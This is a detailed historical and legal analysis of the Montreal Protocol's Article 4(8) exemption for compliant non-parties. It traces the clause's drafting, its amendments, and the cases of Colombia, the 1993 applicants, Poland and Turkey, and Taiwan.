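# The Montreal Protocol clause that lets compliant non-parties trade as if they were parties

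## The ozone treaty's trade ban and the clause that can lift it

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty under which governments agreed to cut back, and later to end, the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Ozone there absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation. The best known of the chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once standard in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The treaty entered into force on 1 January 1989 and reached universal ratification in 2009, according to *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*, a chapter by the World Trade Organization's secretariat.

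Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the protocol at Montreal, which left most of the world outside it. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and a tonne released anywhere thins the ozone layer everywhere. A country that stayed out could therefore offset part of the treaty's cuts by building new plants and selling to the countries that were closing theirs. The U.S. Department of State's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a cable sent to all American embassies a month after the signing, called such countries "pollution havens".

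Article 4 of the Protocol bans parties from buying ozone-depleting chemicals from states that have not joined, or selling the chemicals to them. In 1997, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, described this use of trade restrictions as novel. Under Article 4(8), a state that has not joined can have the ban lifted if it keeps to the treaty's limits and submits data to show it.

### Layers of membership

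The treaty limits both production and consumption of most of the chemicals it lists. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a tonne sitting unused in a warehouse counts as consumed. The original text, printed in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required each party to hold its consumption of five CFCs to the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. Consumption of three halons only had to stop growing. Later decisions required developed countries to cut halons to zero in 1994 and CFCs to zero in 1996. Developing countries that consume less than 0.3 kilograms a head may comply ten years late under Article 5, and are called Article 5 parties.

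The parties can tighten these controls in two ways, and the difference matters for trade. An *adjustment* speeds up the schedule for a chemical already on the list and binds every party, normally six months after the official notice goes out. An *amendment* can add new chemicals but binds only the states that ratify it. There have been five amendments, named after the cities where the parties adopted them: London (1990), Copenhagen (1992), Montreal (1997), Beijing (1999) and Kigali (2016). A government that ratified the 1987 treaty and nothing since has obligations only on CFCs and halons. The first four amendments reached universal ratification only in 2014, and 50 parties had not ratified Kigali when the WTO secretariat wrote its chapter.

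Four institutions run the system. The Meeting of the Parties, a yearly conference, makes the decisions. The Ozone Secretariat, an office of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), organises the meetings and collects each country's figures. The Implementation Committee, which has ten member parties, reviews data and cases of non-compliance and sends recommendations to the Meeting. It has also reviewed the figures of non-parties that asked for the exemption, before the Meeting decided. The Multilateral Fund, which the parties set up in 1990, pays for technology and other compliance costs in Article 5 parties, but gives nothing to non-parties, even those that comply.

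### What Article 4 bans

The 1987 treaty restricted imports from non-parties more broadly than exports to them. Every party had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force, but the export ban, due in 1993, applied only to developing-country parties. Developed countries could keep selling to non-parties, although a rule in Article 3 penalized those sales, as the arithmetic below shows. The London Amendment extended the export ban to all parties and added bans for a second list of chemicals (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1993). Later amendments added the remaining bans, some of them years after the limits on the chemicals themselves. The full set appears in the consolidated treaty text, the NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances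 that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. For bans timed from an amendment's entry into force, the table gives the resulting date if the sources establish it.

| Chemicals | Source of the ban | Imports from outsiders | Exports to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs and halons (Annex A) | 1987 text, London | 1 January 1990 | 1 January 1993 |
| Further CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform (Annex B) | London | by 10 August 1993 | 10 August 1993 |
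| HBFCs (bromine-containing relatives of HCFCs) | Copenhagen | by 14 June 1995 | 14 June 1995 |
| Methyl bromide (a fumigant) | Montreal | within a year of the amendment's entry into force | one year after its entry into force |
| HCFCs (the first substitutes for CFCs) | Beijing | 1 January 2004 | 1 January 2004 |
| Bromochloromethane | Beijing | by 26 February 2003 | by 26 February 2003 |
| HFCs (later substitutes, which warm the climate) | Kigali | 2033 | 2033 |

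Article 4 covers products as well as bulk chemicals. It required the parties to list products that contain the substances and to ban imports of those products from non-parties within a year of the list taking effect. A party could opt out by objecting to the list. For goods made *with* the chemicals but not containing them, such as a circuit board cleaned in a CFC solvent, the parties only had to determine whether a ban was feasible. Both measures concern only imports from non-parties, not exports to them.

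The article also places two weaker duties on parties. They must discourage the export to non-parties of technology for producing or using the chemicals, and they must not give new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce them. Neither rule covers equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals, or for developing alternatives.

### The exemption, piece by piece

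In its current form, Article 4(8) allows imports from and exports to "any State not party to this Protocol" if a meeting of the parties has determined that the state is "in full compliance with Article 2, Articles 2A to 2J and this Article" and if the state has submitted data to that effect.

Any state outside the treaty can benefit from the clause. So can a state that has joined the treaty but not one of its amendments, for the chemicals that amendment covers. Article 4(9), which the London Amendment added, includes this second group.

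The compliance test covers Articles 2A to 2J, which limit production and consumption chemical by chemical, and "this Article", meaning Article 4 itself. A non-party must therefore run its own trade ban against other non-parties. Without that condition, an exempt state could buy CFCs from a non-party with lax controls and pass them on to parties. The test omits the duty to license imports and exports (Article 4B). It also omits the article on the Multilateral Fund (Article 10), so a rich non-party could in principle trade like a party without paying into the fund. Article 5, which gives the ten-year delay to "any Party that is a developing country", is not in the test either. On the words alone, a poor non-party would have to meet the rich countries' timetable.

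Article 7 requires parties to report their production, imports and exports of each chemical within nine months of the end of each year. They must also provide figures for a base year (1986 for CFCs and halons), or the best available estimates. Amounts destroyed must be reported separately, as must, since the London Amendment, amounts used as raw material for other chemicals. A non-party has no such duty and has to volunteer its data. The figures are the government's own, and Article 4(8) does not provide for inspection.

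The Meeting of the Parties decides whether to exempt a non-party, so a country cannot exempt itself by complying, nor can a single trading partner exempt it. The applicant may attend as an observer. Article 4(8) does not specify the majority required, although the treaty does so for adjustments. Parties must first try to reach consensus on an adjustment. As a last resort, they can adopt it with two thirds of the parties present and voting and, since the London Amendment, a majority among developing-country parties and a majority among the rest. The voting rule for exemptions has to come from the rules of procedure, which the treaty required the first meeting to adopt by consensus.

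The exemption covers trade in the chemicals, the products containing them and the products made with them. It does not apply to the paragraphs on technology and subsidies, so parties must still discourage technology exports to an exempt state. Under the clause, trade with that state "may be permitted", so parties no longer have to ban it, but they are not required to trade.

The clause sets no time limit on the exemption and no procedure for renewing or withdrawing it. Earlier drafts did set a limit, and they show what the negotiators thought the clause was for.

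### Why the negotiators wanted it

They worried about trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade treaty until the WTO took over in 1995, obliges members to treat one another's goods alike. A government that accepted CFCs from Canada but refused identical CFCs from Brazil, only because Canada had joined an environmental treaty, would be discriminating on its face. GATT's Article XX allows exceptions for measures that protect human, animal or plant life or health, or that conserve exhaustible natural resources, unless the measures amount to "arbitrary or unjustifiable" discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail.

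A sub-group on trade discussed this in Vienna in February 1987. According to UNEP's report of the session, the sub-group provisionally concluded that the health exception, and possibly the resources exception, would cover the ban if the parties could show that it was not arbitrary. Several experts went further, saying that discrimination "would not arise at all" if the ban exempted non-parties that could demonstrate full compliance. The ban would then depend on whether a country controlled its CFCs, not on whether it had joined the treaty. In GATT's terms, a country's CFC policy is one of the "conditions" that make two countries comparable, so a non-party with the same policy as a party deserves the same treatment.

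There is good evidence that GATT motivated the exemption, but it does not show that anyone thought the exemption legally necessary. The sub-group believed it had a defence without the exemption, which made that defence safer. The experts also pointed to models for the exemption in the endangered-species convention (CITES) and in a resolution on waste exports under the London Dumping Convention.

UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records that in April a legal expert from GATT told the negotiators much the same about the health exception. The expert cautioned that GATT's members would judge the matter, normally after one of them complained about another, and that a challenge became likelier the more goods the ban covered. The expert described the second point as practical, not legal. After the signing, the U.S. Department of State flatly told its embassies in a cable that the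 Protocol was GATT-consistent and promised a paper from the trade office for any government that doubted it. The cable's summary of the trade measures omits the exemption, so it doesn't directly show how much weight Washington gave it.

In February 1987 the sub-group wrote the exemption, in brackets, into five separate paragraphs, including those on technology and subsidies. A non-party that complied and reported was exempt automatically, without a decision by any meeting. By April the exemption was in a single paragraph that covered only imports, with a time limit counted from the treaty's entry into force. The July text, UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol on [Chlorofluorocarbons] [and Other Ozone-Depleting Substances]* (1987), set the limit at two or three years and raised the option of reserving the exemption for signatories. Only a meeting of the parties could extend it, for at most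 another two or three years, after finding that the extension fitted the treaty's aim of protecting the ozone layer. The lawyers who prepared that draft noted in a footnote that the paragraph's objectives still had to be defined before they could word it properly.

Their complaint was fair, because the text mixed two competing ideas. One was a short exemption for signatories, to cover the months between signing and ratifying. The other was an exemption with no time limit, open to any country, which would be a standing alternative to membership. The final version in September adopted the second idea and dropped both the time limit and the signatory option. But it kept the July draft's requirement for a decision by the Meeting and moved it to the front, so a non-party needed a determination from the first day.

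The negotiators may never have agreed on the main purpose of the trade measures. Duncan Brack reports that they disagreed in retrospect about the relative importance of two aims, which were to draw as many countries as possible into the treaty and to stop production from moving to those that stayed out. The exemption does not undermine the second aim, since producers cannot escape the limits by moving to a country that keeps to them. It fits less well with the first, since it lets a country avoid the trade ban without joining. The US representative had said in April that the protocol should make it "unprofitable" for countries not to accept their share of responsibility, which did not quite cover a country that accepted its share but stayed outside the treaty.

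### How the clause grew after 1987

The original exemption covered only imports, so a party could buy from a compliant non-party. This matched the original bans fairly well, because developed countries could still export to non-parties. Once the London Amendment banned those exports for every party, an exemption limited to imports would have let a compliant non-party sell CFCs to parties but not buy any from them. The amendment therefore added exports to Article 4(8), and the change took effect on 10 August 1992.

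Later amendments mostly added to the list of articles a non-party must comply with to qualify. UNEP's *Parties that have filed a request to make use of Article 4* (2003), a note by the Ozone Secretariat, sets the versions of the clause side by side. The 1987 version required compliance with Article 2, which then contained all the limits, and with Article 4. The London Amendment added Articles 2A to 2E, Copenhagen added 2G (HBFCs), Montreal added 2H (methyl bromide), and Beijing replaced the list with "Articles 2A to 2I". Kigali extended the range to 2J, which covers HFCs.

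The Copenhagen amendment also created limits on HCFCs, in Article 2F, but the exemption test did not include Article 2F until the Beijing amendment, which also introduced the trade ban on HCFCs. Copenhagen limited methyl bromide too, and the next amendment added those limits to the test and banned trade in the chemical with non-parties. The drafters seem to have matched the test to the trade bans rather than to the treaty's limits as a whole, so a non-party had to meet the controls on a chemical once parties could refuse to trade in it.

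Article 4(9) changed the clause more than any of these. It provides that, for the purposes of Article 4, a "State not party to this Protocol" includes a state, or a body such as the European Community, that has not agreed to be bound by the controls in effect for a particular chemical. A country that has ratified the 1987 treaty and the London Amendment but not the Copenhagen Amendment is therefore a party for CFCs and carbon tetrachloride, and trades in them freely with other parties. But it is a non-party for HBFCs, so parties to the Copenhagen Amendment must stop trading HBFCs with it.

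This gave each amendment its own trade ban, which gave states a reason to ratify it. It also meant that, after 1990, existing parties that were slow to ratify an amendment could use the Article 4(8) exemption. These states could show their figures far more easily, since they already reported to the Secretariat every year. The definition works well as long as a single amendment controls each chemical. For HCFCs, however, the Copenhagen Amendment limited consumption and the Beijing Amendment limited production, and in 2003 the parties disagreed over which of the two a state had to ratify.

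### The exporter's account

Even a lawful sale to an outsider can carry a cost, because of how Article 3 defines consumption. The basic formula is

consumption = production + imports − exports

with each quantity in tonnes multiplied by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, a measure of its destructive power relative to CFC-11. Article 3(c) then makes an exception. From 1 January 1993 a party may no longer subtract its exports to non-parties.

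Suppose a party produces 100 tonnes of CFC-11, whose ozone-depleting potential is 1, imports 20 tonnes, and exports 20 tonnes to other parties and 10 to a non-party. The basic formula subtracts all 30 tonnes of exports, so consumption is 100 + 20 − 30 = 90. Under Article 3(c) the party subtracts only the 20 tonnes that went to other parties, so its consumption is 100 + 20 − 20 = 100. If its limit for the year is 95, the 10 tonnes exported to the non-party put it in breach. If those 10 tonnes were halon-1301, whose potential is 10, they would add 100 to its calculated consumption instead of 10.

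The rule makes sense for an ordinary non-party, which has no limits under the treaty. When one party sells to another, the tonne is subtracted from the seller's total and added to the buyer's, so it always counts against a party's limit. If sellers could also subtract sales to countries without limits, those tonnes would count against no limit. Article 3(c) prevents this by keeping them in the seller's total. The negotiators added this rule late. The April 1987 draft left open how to count exports to countries outside the treaty, and the July draft subtracted all exports.

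Going by the wording, an exemption under Article 4(8) probably does not restore the subtraction. The clause begins "Notwithstanding the provisions of this Article", and "this Article" is Article 4, so the exemption lifts the ban but leaves Article 3 unchanged. The London Amendment weakly supports this reading. It rewrote Article 4(8) to allow exports, but it revised Article 3 only to add references to the new chemicals and their limits, and kept the sentence about non-parties.

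The purpose of the rule supports the opposite reading. An exempt state has proved that it keeps to the limits, so it counts the ten tonnes in its own consumption, and the worry about vanishing tonnes does not apply. If the seller counts them as well, ten tonnes of CFC become twenty in the accounts. Quite possibly nobody in London thought about this conflict. It could not arise under the 1987 text, because the exemption then covered only imports.

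The question matters in practice because exempt states are the main customers to whom Article 3(c) could still apply. Since 1993, a party to the London Amendment has been barred from exporting CFCs and halons to any state wholly outside the treaty unless that state is exempt. If the literal reading is right, an exempt state can sell on the same terms as a party but remains at a disadvantage when buying, because a supplier near its limit will prefer customers whose purchases it can subtract from its consumption.

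States that are behind on a single amendment may escape this. Article 4(9) widens the meaning of "State not party" only "for the purposes of this Article", while Article 3 refers simply to "non-Parties". A party to the Protocol that has not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment is therefore arguably still a party when the country supplying it calculates its own consumption under Article 3.

### The clause in national law: New Zealand

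A determination by the Meeting of the Parties has no effect at a port until national law implements it, as New Zealand's does explicitly. New Zealand's statute on ozone-depleting chemicals already had an exception for imports from countries in compliance with Articles 2 and 4, the test in the 1987 treaty. The New Zealand Government's *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Act 1993* followed the London Amendment closely, adding Articles 2A to 2E to that list and restricting exports as well. From 1 April 1993, nobody could export the bulk chemicals to a country that was neither a party nor determined to be in full compliance.

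The New Zealand Government's *Ozone Layer Protection Regulations 1996* call such a place a "complying country". The definition refers to a determination made in accordance with the Protocol, and makes a certificate from the Minister of Foreign Affairs conclusive evidence of whether a country is a complying country. An importer therefore cannot use production statistics to argue in court that its supplier's country deserves the status. Customs officers need to know only what the minister has certified, so they do not have to judge any country's CFC figures.

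The same regulations apply Article 4(9) by listing which amendment a country must have joined to count as a "party" for each substance. A country need only have joined the Copenhagen Amendment for HCFCs, HBFCs and methyl bromide, the Beijing Amendment for bromochloromethane, and the Kigali Amendment for HFCs. The New Zealand Government's *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2018* added the line on Kigali and changed "2I" to "2J" in the definition of a complying country, so that the definition now covers the limits on HFCs.

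The status now makes little practical difference in New Zealand, which prohibits imports of new bulk CFCs, halons, HCFCs and most of the other listed chemicals from every country, party or not. Among the bulk chemicals, it still matters for methyl bromide, which a wholesaler with a permit may import from a party or a complying country to fumigate goods for quarantine or before shipment.

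## Colombia and the first applicants, 1992 to 1995

Colombia was the first country to use the exemption. The parties granted it in November 1992 at their fourth yearly meeting, in Copenhagen, five weeks before the ban on selling CFCs and halons to countries outside the treaty took effect on 1 January 1993. Representatives of 25 non-parties attended the meeting, according to UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992).

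The meeting also decided which countries the ban would cover. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/17A*, parties had to stop exporting CFCs and halons only to countries that had never joined the 1987 treaty. Countries that had joined but had not ratified the London Amendment could keep buying them. These countries could lose access only to the chemicals the amendment had added, and only from 10 August 1993.

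Some developing countries worried instead that using their ten-year delay might make them non-parties. The chairman of the legal drafting group, speaking for himself, told the meeting that a developing country that delayed its cuts as the treaty allowed was still a party in every sense. Nobody objected, although he added that only the parties could interpret the treaty with authority.

### Colombia's exemption

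UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* exempted Colombia by name. The exemption began on 1 January 1993 and was to last until the Protocol and the London Amendment entered into force for Colombia. The stated grounds were that Colombia fully complied with the treaty's limits and with Article 4, and that it had sent its data to the Ozone Secretariat before the meeting and then to the meeting itself.

The decision had no expiry date and included no request for new figures from Colombia in later years, so the exemption would have continued, at least on paper, if Colombia had never ratified. Colombia's delegate thanked the meeting, promised to speed up ratification and hoped to attend the next meeting as a party. But Colombia was still a non-party at the Bangkok meeting in November 1993 and first attended as a party in October 1994. It was therefore an exempt non-party for at least ten months and at most 21.

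To be in "full compliance" in 1992, a country only had to keep its annual consumption of CFCs and halons at or below 1986 levels. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), a country could consume 150 per cent of its 1986 total of CFCs over the eighteen months from July 1991 to December 1992, which is equivalent to the 1986 level per year. Halon consumption in 1992 also could not exceed the 1986 level. The limits on the London chemicals did not start until 1993.

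This was still an achievement for a developing country. Consumption in the developing-country parties had risen by 54 per cent overall, as UNEP's executive director told the Bangkok meeting. But CFC consumption had to drop to 25 per cent of the 1986 level in 1994, two years before the complete phase-out. Colombia's 1992 figures were weak evidence that it would meet those limits, and its exemption did not require it to show that it had.

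### An offer to every other outsider

UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* then gave any non-party until 31 March 1993 to notify the Secretariat that it was in full compliance and to send supporting data. A country that did both would provisionally count as compliant until the parties' next meeting, in November 1993. The Secretariat would pass the data to the Implementation Committee and the parties before that meeting, where the parties would make the final decision.

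In Copenhagen the parties reversed the order of steps in Article 4(8). They made the determination in advance for any country that met a description, without knowing which countries would qualify or what their figures would be. The result was close to the automatic exemption that negotiators had drafted in February 1987 and later dropped.

One delegation called it "problematic" to depart from the treaty's text through a simple decision, and hoped it would not set a precedent. Another replied that this was a provisional interpretation of the text, not an exception to it. The same meeting had just affirmed that legal interpretation rests ultimately with the parties, which slightly supports the reply. The objection still seems stronger, because it is hard to read a country's own declaration as a finding by the Meeting that the country complies, though the word "provisionally" limited the harm.

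The offer was also narrower than Colombia's exemption. It lifted only the two export bans, in paragraphs 2 and 2 bis of Article 4, so parties could sell to these countries but still could not buy from them. This limit mattered to a country that hoped to export, but not to one that imported all its CFCs.

British officials understood the offer as automatic. A summary by the Global Atmosphere Division (1993), a British government office, said that non-parties would be exempt if they declared compliance and supplied data by 31 March. Hong Kong, then a British territory, was one applicant. A Foreign and Commonwealth Office paper on its case covers what data the decision required, whether Hong Kong had provided it, and whether Hong Kong complied. The aim was for Hong Kong to be "deemed a Party" and therefore exempt from the trade controls after 10 August. Hong Kong could rely on a member government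 for this work, unlike Taiwan, which could not join the treaty.

### Twenty-two applications in one day

The Implementation Committee reviewed the applications in Geneva on 26 August 1993. Seven of its ten members attended: Argentina, Austria, Cameroon, South Korea, Thailand, Uganda and the United States. The applications were one of five substantive items on the agenda, according to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1993).

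The Committee found that thirteen applicants had satisfied the decision and asked nine for more information. David Victor, a researcher at an institute in Austria who wrote the first independent assessment of the Committee, gives the same totals in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (1996), although he counts Hong Kong as a state. The totals exclude Colombia because it already had its own decision.

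The table lists all 22 applicants, plus Colombia. The last column gives the latest date, up to October 1994, for which the records of these meetings show each one outside the treaty or the amendment.

| Applicant | Had not joined | Data in August 1993 | Still outside in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | the 1987 treaty | not reviewed, already exempt | November 1993 |
| Guyana | the 1987 treaty | accepted | August 1993 |
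| Lithuania | the 1987 treaty | accepted | October 1994 |
| Myanmar, Viet Nam | the 1987 treaty | accepted | November 1993 |
| Comoros, Laos | the 1987 treaty | incomplete | November 1993 |
| Congo, Dominican Republic, Gabon, Madagascar, Mali, Suriname | the 1987 treaty | incomplete | August 1993 |
| Belgium, Hong Kong, Nicaragua, Sudan, Uruguay, Yugoslavia | the London Amendment | accepted | August 1993 |
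| Jordan | the London Amendment | accepted | November 1993 |
| Malta | the London Amendment | incomplete | November 1993 |
| Poland, Turkey | the London Amendment | accepted | October 1994 |

The treaty had been in force since January 1989, so Myanmar, Viet Nam, Comoros and Laos had stayed out for almost five years by the Bangkok meeting. Sudan joined while the offer was open. It was entirely outside the treaty in November 1992, but by August 1993 it lacked only the London Amendment. Lithuania seems to have joined the 1987 treaty between October 1994 and December 1995, because Victor reports that by the later date the Committee was pressing it only to ratify the London Amendment.

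All nine unsuccessful applicants fell short because information was missing. The Committee did not find that any of them consumed too much, and its report does not specify which figures were missing. The Committee asked the Secretariat to seek the missing information so that the November meeting could consider complete files.

Submitting the required paperwork was a demanding test at the time. The Committee noted at the same meeting that only 55 of the 100 parties due to report had met their obligations. Twelve parties that had ratified before the end of 1991, including Italy, had never sent any data. Two of the seven members present, Argentina and Uganda, had yet to submit their own figures for 1990, 1991 and 1992. The Committee invited the twelve parties to explain themselves, whereas a non-party that sent no data faced a trade ban.

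### How far anyone checked the figures

The Committee checked the data for gaps but not for accuracy. Victor found that neither the Secretariat nor any party had ever formally questioned the accuracy of reported data, and that the Committee had never tried to verify any, although its mandate allowed it to. The Secretariat did review incoming figures and contacted governments directly if the figures seemed unreasonable, but its reports to the Committee covered only missing data. Victor was describing reported data in general, but the Committee's account of the 22 applications fits his description, since the only problem it mentions is missing information.

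The Committee had good reason for doubt. Earlier that day, the coordinator of UNEP's programme for helping countries phase out the chemicals had told members that many governments relied on figures volunteered by industry associations. He said that customs codes worked reasonably well for pure chemicals but poorly for mixtures, and that the most reliable data came from countries that required a special import licence. Most of the applicants were developing countries, and the World Bank's representative said that some developing countries had no system for monitoring imports.

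Parties had to report their exports to non-parties separately, so the Committee could have made a rough check of an applicant's declared imports against the exports its suppliers had declared. No such comparison appears in the Committee's report.

The parties were also in a weak position to demand proof that applicants were enforcing their own trade bans, because in Decision IV/17A they had to urge some parties to report how they were applying Article 4.

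The accepted figures may still have been correct. Victor thought that data quality had not yet been a serious problem for the ozone treaty, because of the kind of chemicals and commitments involved. But Lithuania's case shows that the Committee's approval was a poor guide to later compliance. The Committee accepted Lithuania's data in August 1993. By 1998 the parties had found the country in non-compliance, and UNEP's *Recommendations of the Implementation Committee of the Montreal Protocol (1990-2000)* (2002) lists seven recommendations on its case. The most likely explanation is that the limits had fallen to zero in the meantime, so a country could pass with honest data in 1993 and fail a few years later.

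### The parties withdraw the offer

At their meeting in Bangkok in November 1993, when a final decision had been promised, the parties did not rule on each country individually. In the first paragraph of UNEP's *Decision V/3*, they noted the information they had received and asked the Secretariat to tell the applicants that the trade restrictions applied to all non-parties. Viet Nam and Myanmar lost their exemption, although both had satisfied the Committee in August and had delegates in Bangkok. The parties did not find that either country had broken the limits, but they made no determination, and without one the ban applied.

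The provisional exemption was short for the applicants that lacked only the London Amendment. The ban on selling them the London chemicals began on 10 August, fourteen weeks before the Bangkok meeting opened on 17 November.

The parties extended the exemption for four countries, Jordan, Malta, Poland and Turkey, until the next yearly meeting. All four had asked for an extension while they finished ratifying the London Amendment. Malta, whose data had been incomplete in August, had since submitted what was required. Each country had to send figures by 31 March 1994 showing that it had complied throughout 1993.

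These four had asked for more time and were on their way to ratifying. Belgium, Uruguay and others had also passed the August review, but the decision does not extend their exemptions, so compliance alone does not explain why the four succeeded. UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993) records a similar plea from one unnamed delegate, who argued that his country complied but had not finished ratifying. In practice the exemption had become a temporary measure for countries about to join, much like the short exemption for signatories that negotiators had considered in July 1987 and left out of the treaty.

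All four countries had joined the 1987 treaty. The same Bangkok meeting elected Jordan to the Implementation Committee, which would review the exempt countries' data, and Poland to the committee that ran the Multilateral Fund. A rule barred members from helping to draft recommendations on matters that involved their own country.

Decision V/3 exempts the four from the "trade controls in Articles 2, 2A to 2E and 4", although only Article 4 contains trade bans. The parties cannot have meant to lift the limits in the other articles, because the same paragraph required the four to prove that they were meeting those limits. The exemption seems to cover all of Article 4, so the four could probably sell to parties as well as buy from them.

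The decision's last paragraph closed the route that the parties had opened in Copenhagen by requiring any future exemption "of this nature" to meet the requirements of Article 4(8). That condition makes little sense unless the 1992 offer had fallen short of those requirements, though the parties did not admit this. The delegation that had feared a precedent got what it wanted. The parties adopted the decision by consensus, and the report records no comment on it.

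### Poland, Turkey and "treatment as Parties"

Only Poland and Turkey remained by the next meeting, in Nairobi in October 1994. Jordan and Malta had presumably ratified. The Implementation Committee prepared a text on 3 October, three days before the meeting opened, and the parties adopted it almost unchanged as UNEP's *Decision VI/4*.

The decision notes that both countries had submitted data demonstrating full compliance in 1993. It asks them for new data by 31 March 1995 to establish their "continued eligibility" under Article 4(8) for "treatment as Parties" during 1995–1996. A final line, absent from the Committee's draft, welcomes their intention to ratify the London Amendment in 1995. The decision does not explicitly grant an exemption for the year ahead. A reader has to infer one from the word "continued", which implies that the countries were already eligible.

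This still followed Article 4(8) more closely than the 1992 offer had. The parties were considering specific countries, and they had a full year's figures for each, a recommendation from the Committee and a date for the next set of data. Colombia's exemption had come with no such date.

The phrase "treatment as Parties" goes further than the treaty, which only allows the trade ban to be lifted. Read literally, it might mean that sales to an exempt state do not count against the supplier's own limit. But the decision ties the phrase to Article 4(8), so it was probably shorthand for lifting the ban. The British paper on Hong Kong had used almost the same expression a year earlier.

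UNEP's *Report of the 6th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1994) lists 139 parties to the Protocol and 93 to the London Amendment. That left 46 that had joined the Protocol but not the amendment, and the Nairobi decision exempted only two of them.

Poland's case also shows a weakness in judging a country by the previous year's figures. Its 1993 data showed that it had met limits that were still mild. In 1995 the Committee considered five countries, including Poland, that were expected to miss the coming limits. Victor traces discussion of Poland's possible problems to October 1994, the same meeting at which the Committee recommended continuing its exemption. When Victor wrote, the Committee regarded only Belarus, Russia and Ukraine as out of compliance. Poland needed a second exemption years later.

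### A fallback for the former Soviet republics

The break-up of the Soviet Union had meanwhile created new non-parties. A delegate in Copenhagen, evidently Russia's, had complained that most of the other successor states were not parties. Sales that used to be domestic had become trade with non-parties, subject to Article 4.

The Committee took this up in August 1995 and decided that non-parties with economies in transition (former communist countries) were subject to the ban, and that any party trading with them was in breach. It urged those countries to ratify as soon as possible or, "at a minimum", to submit data under Article 4(8), so that they might be able to import from parties. According to Victor, Armenia, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan were once invited to discuss their situation with the Committee, because they traded with Russia and the parties' decisions about Russian exports could affect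 them.

At the Nairobi meeting, some non-parties with economies in transition had explained that they could not yet join because they lacked the infrastructure to meet the treaty's obligations. The Article 4(8) exemption was a poor fallback for them because applicants had to meet the same limits and produce the same statistics as parties, without waiting for the projects and outside money that were starting to help parties comply.

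## Taiwan, which could not join the treaty

The former Soviet republics could join the treaty but struggled to meet its limits, whereas Taiwan had an industrial economy and a government able to regulate it but could not join. Only states and regional bodies such as the European Community can ratify the Protocol, and most governments did not recognise Taiwan as a state. They recognised the People's Republic of China, which regards Taiwan as one of its provinces.

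Article 4 bans trade with "any State not party to this Protocol", and the exemption in Article 4(8) uses the same words. It was therefore unclear whether the ban applied to Taiwan and, if it did, whether anyone could lift it.

British officials worked on this question from 1991 to 1993 because Hong Kong traded CFCs with Taiwan and because British companies owned plants there. Most of their letters and minutes are in two files at the UK National Archives, FCO 40/4055 and FCO 40/4034.

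In October 1991, the Foreign Office suggested that China would take responsibility for Taiwan when it ratified. Bradley (1991), the Hong Kong government's deputy political adviser, replied in *Hong Kong and the Montreal Protocol* that the government's lawyers could find no case of China either including or excluding Taiwan when it ratified a multilateral treaty. Bradley also doubted that China would want the responsibility, because it did not control Taiwan's industry and the Taiwanese could put it in breach whenever they liked. Hong Kong also worried that if Taiwan's quota counted as part of China's, Hong Kong's own trade with China in products containing CFCs would be very hard to manage. By December 1992 the idea was no longer among the options.

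### Two readings of "State not party"

A Foreign Office minute of 2 December 1992 set out two options for treating Taiwan, and the Department of Trade and Industry restated them in *Montreal Protocol*, a letter of 14 January 1993. Under option (a), Taiwan was not a state, so it could not be a "State not party", and trade with it could continue. Under option (b), Taiwan was outside the treaty like any other non-party, so parties had to ban the trade.

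The US State Department read the treaty as in option (a). So did Japan, according to *Points to make*, a speaking note from the Foreign Office's Environment, Science and Energy Department.

In *Montreal Protocol*, Barrett (1993), the Foreign Office's assistant legal adviser, called option (a) legitimate but "rather literal", and thought it did not fully accord with the treaty's environmental objectives. One purpose of the ban was to keep production from moving to places without limits. Option (a) made Taiwan such a place, because the treaty would not limit how many CFCs it made or sold to parties. Barrett also warned that Britain could not apply this reading to Hong Kong's trade alone, since it would put all of Taiwan's trade outside Article 4.

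An equally literal reading of Article 3 would have worked against Taiwan, because its rule on counting exports refers to "non-Parties", without the word "State". A party could have sold CFCs to Taiwan under option (a), but the sale would probably still have counted against the seller's limit.

Under option (b), the ban on trade with Taiwan might never end, even if Taiwan met every limit in the treaty. Barrett described this possible result as an "unliftable ban". An ordinary non-party could ratify or ask the Meeting of the Parties for an exemption, but Taiwan could not ratify, and China had a seat in the Meeting that would decide on an exemption.

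The Department of Trade and Industry preferred option (a) for commercial reasons as well. It thought a ban might damage British business without necessarily helping the ozone layer, and would probably be out of proportion to any environmental gain.

Option (b) could also have harmed Hong Kong's own application for an exemption. In a paper on that application, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office listed the data Hong Kong had to supply, including evidence that it had imported no CFCs or halons from non-parties since 1 January 1990. If Taiwan was a non-party, any of these chemicals Hong Kong had bought from it since that date would have counted against the application. When officials prepared the paper, they had no figures on where Hong Kong's imports came from.

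### Trade without rights or duties

The Department of Trade and Industry had argued that option (a) would still let Britain press Taiwan to cut its CFCs, and the Foreign Office asked how. In its reply of 4 February, in file FCO 40/4034, the department called the option "expedient" but explained that Taiwan would have no duty under the treaty to limit its CFCs and no right under it to trade with the parties. Parties could still impose the treaty's restrictions on Taiwan if its policy fell short, but they would be acting outside the treaty.

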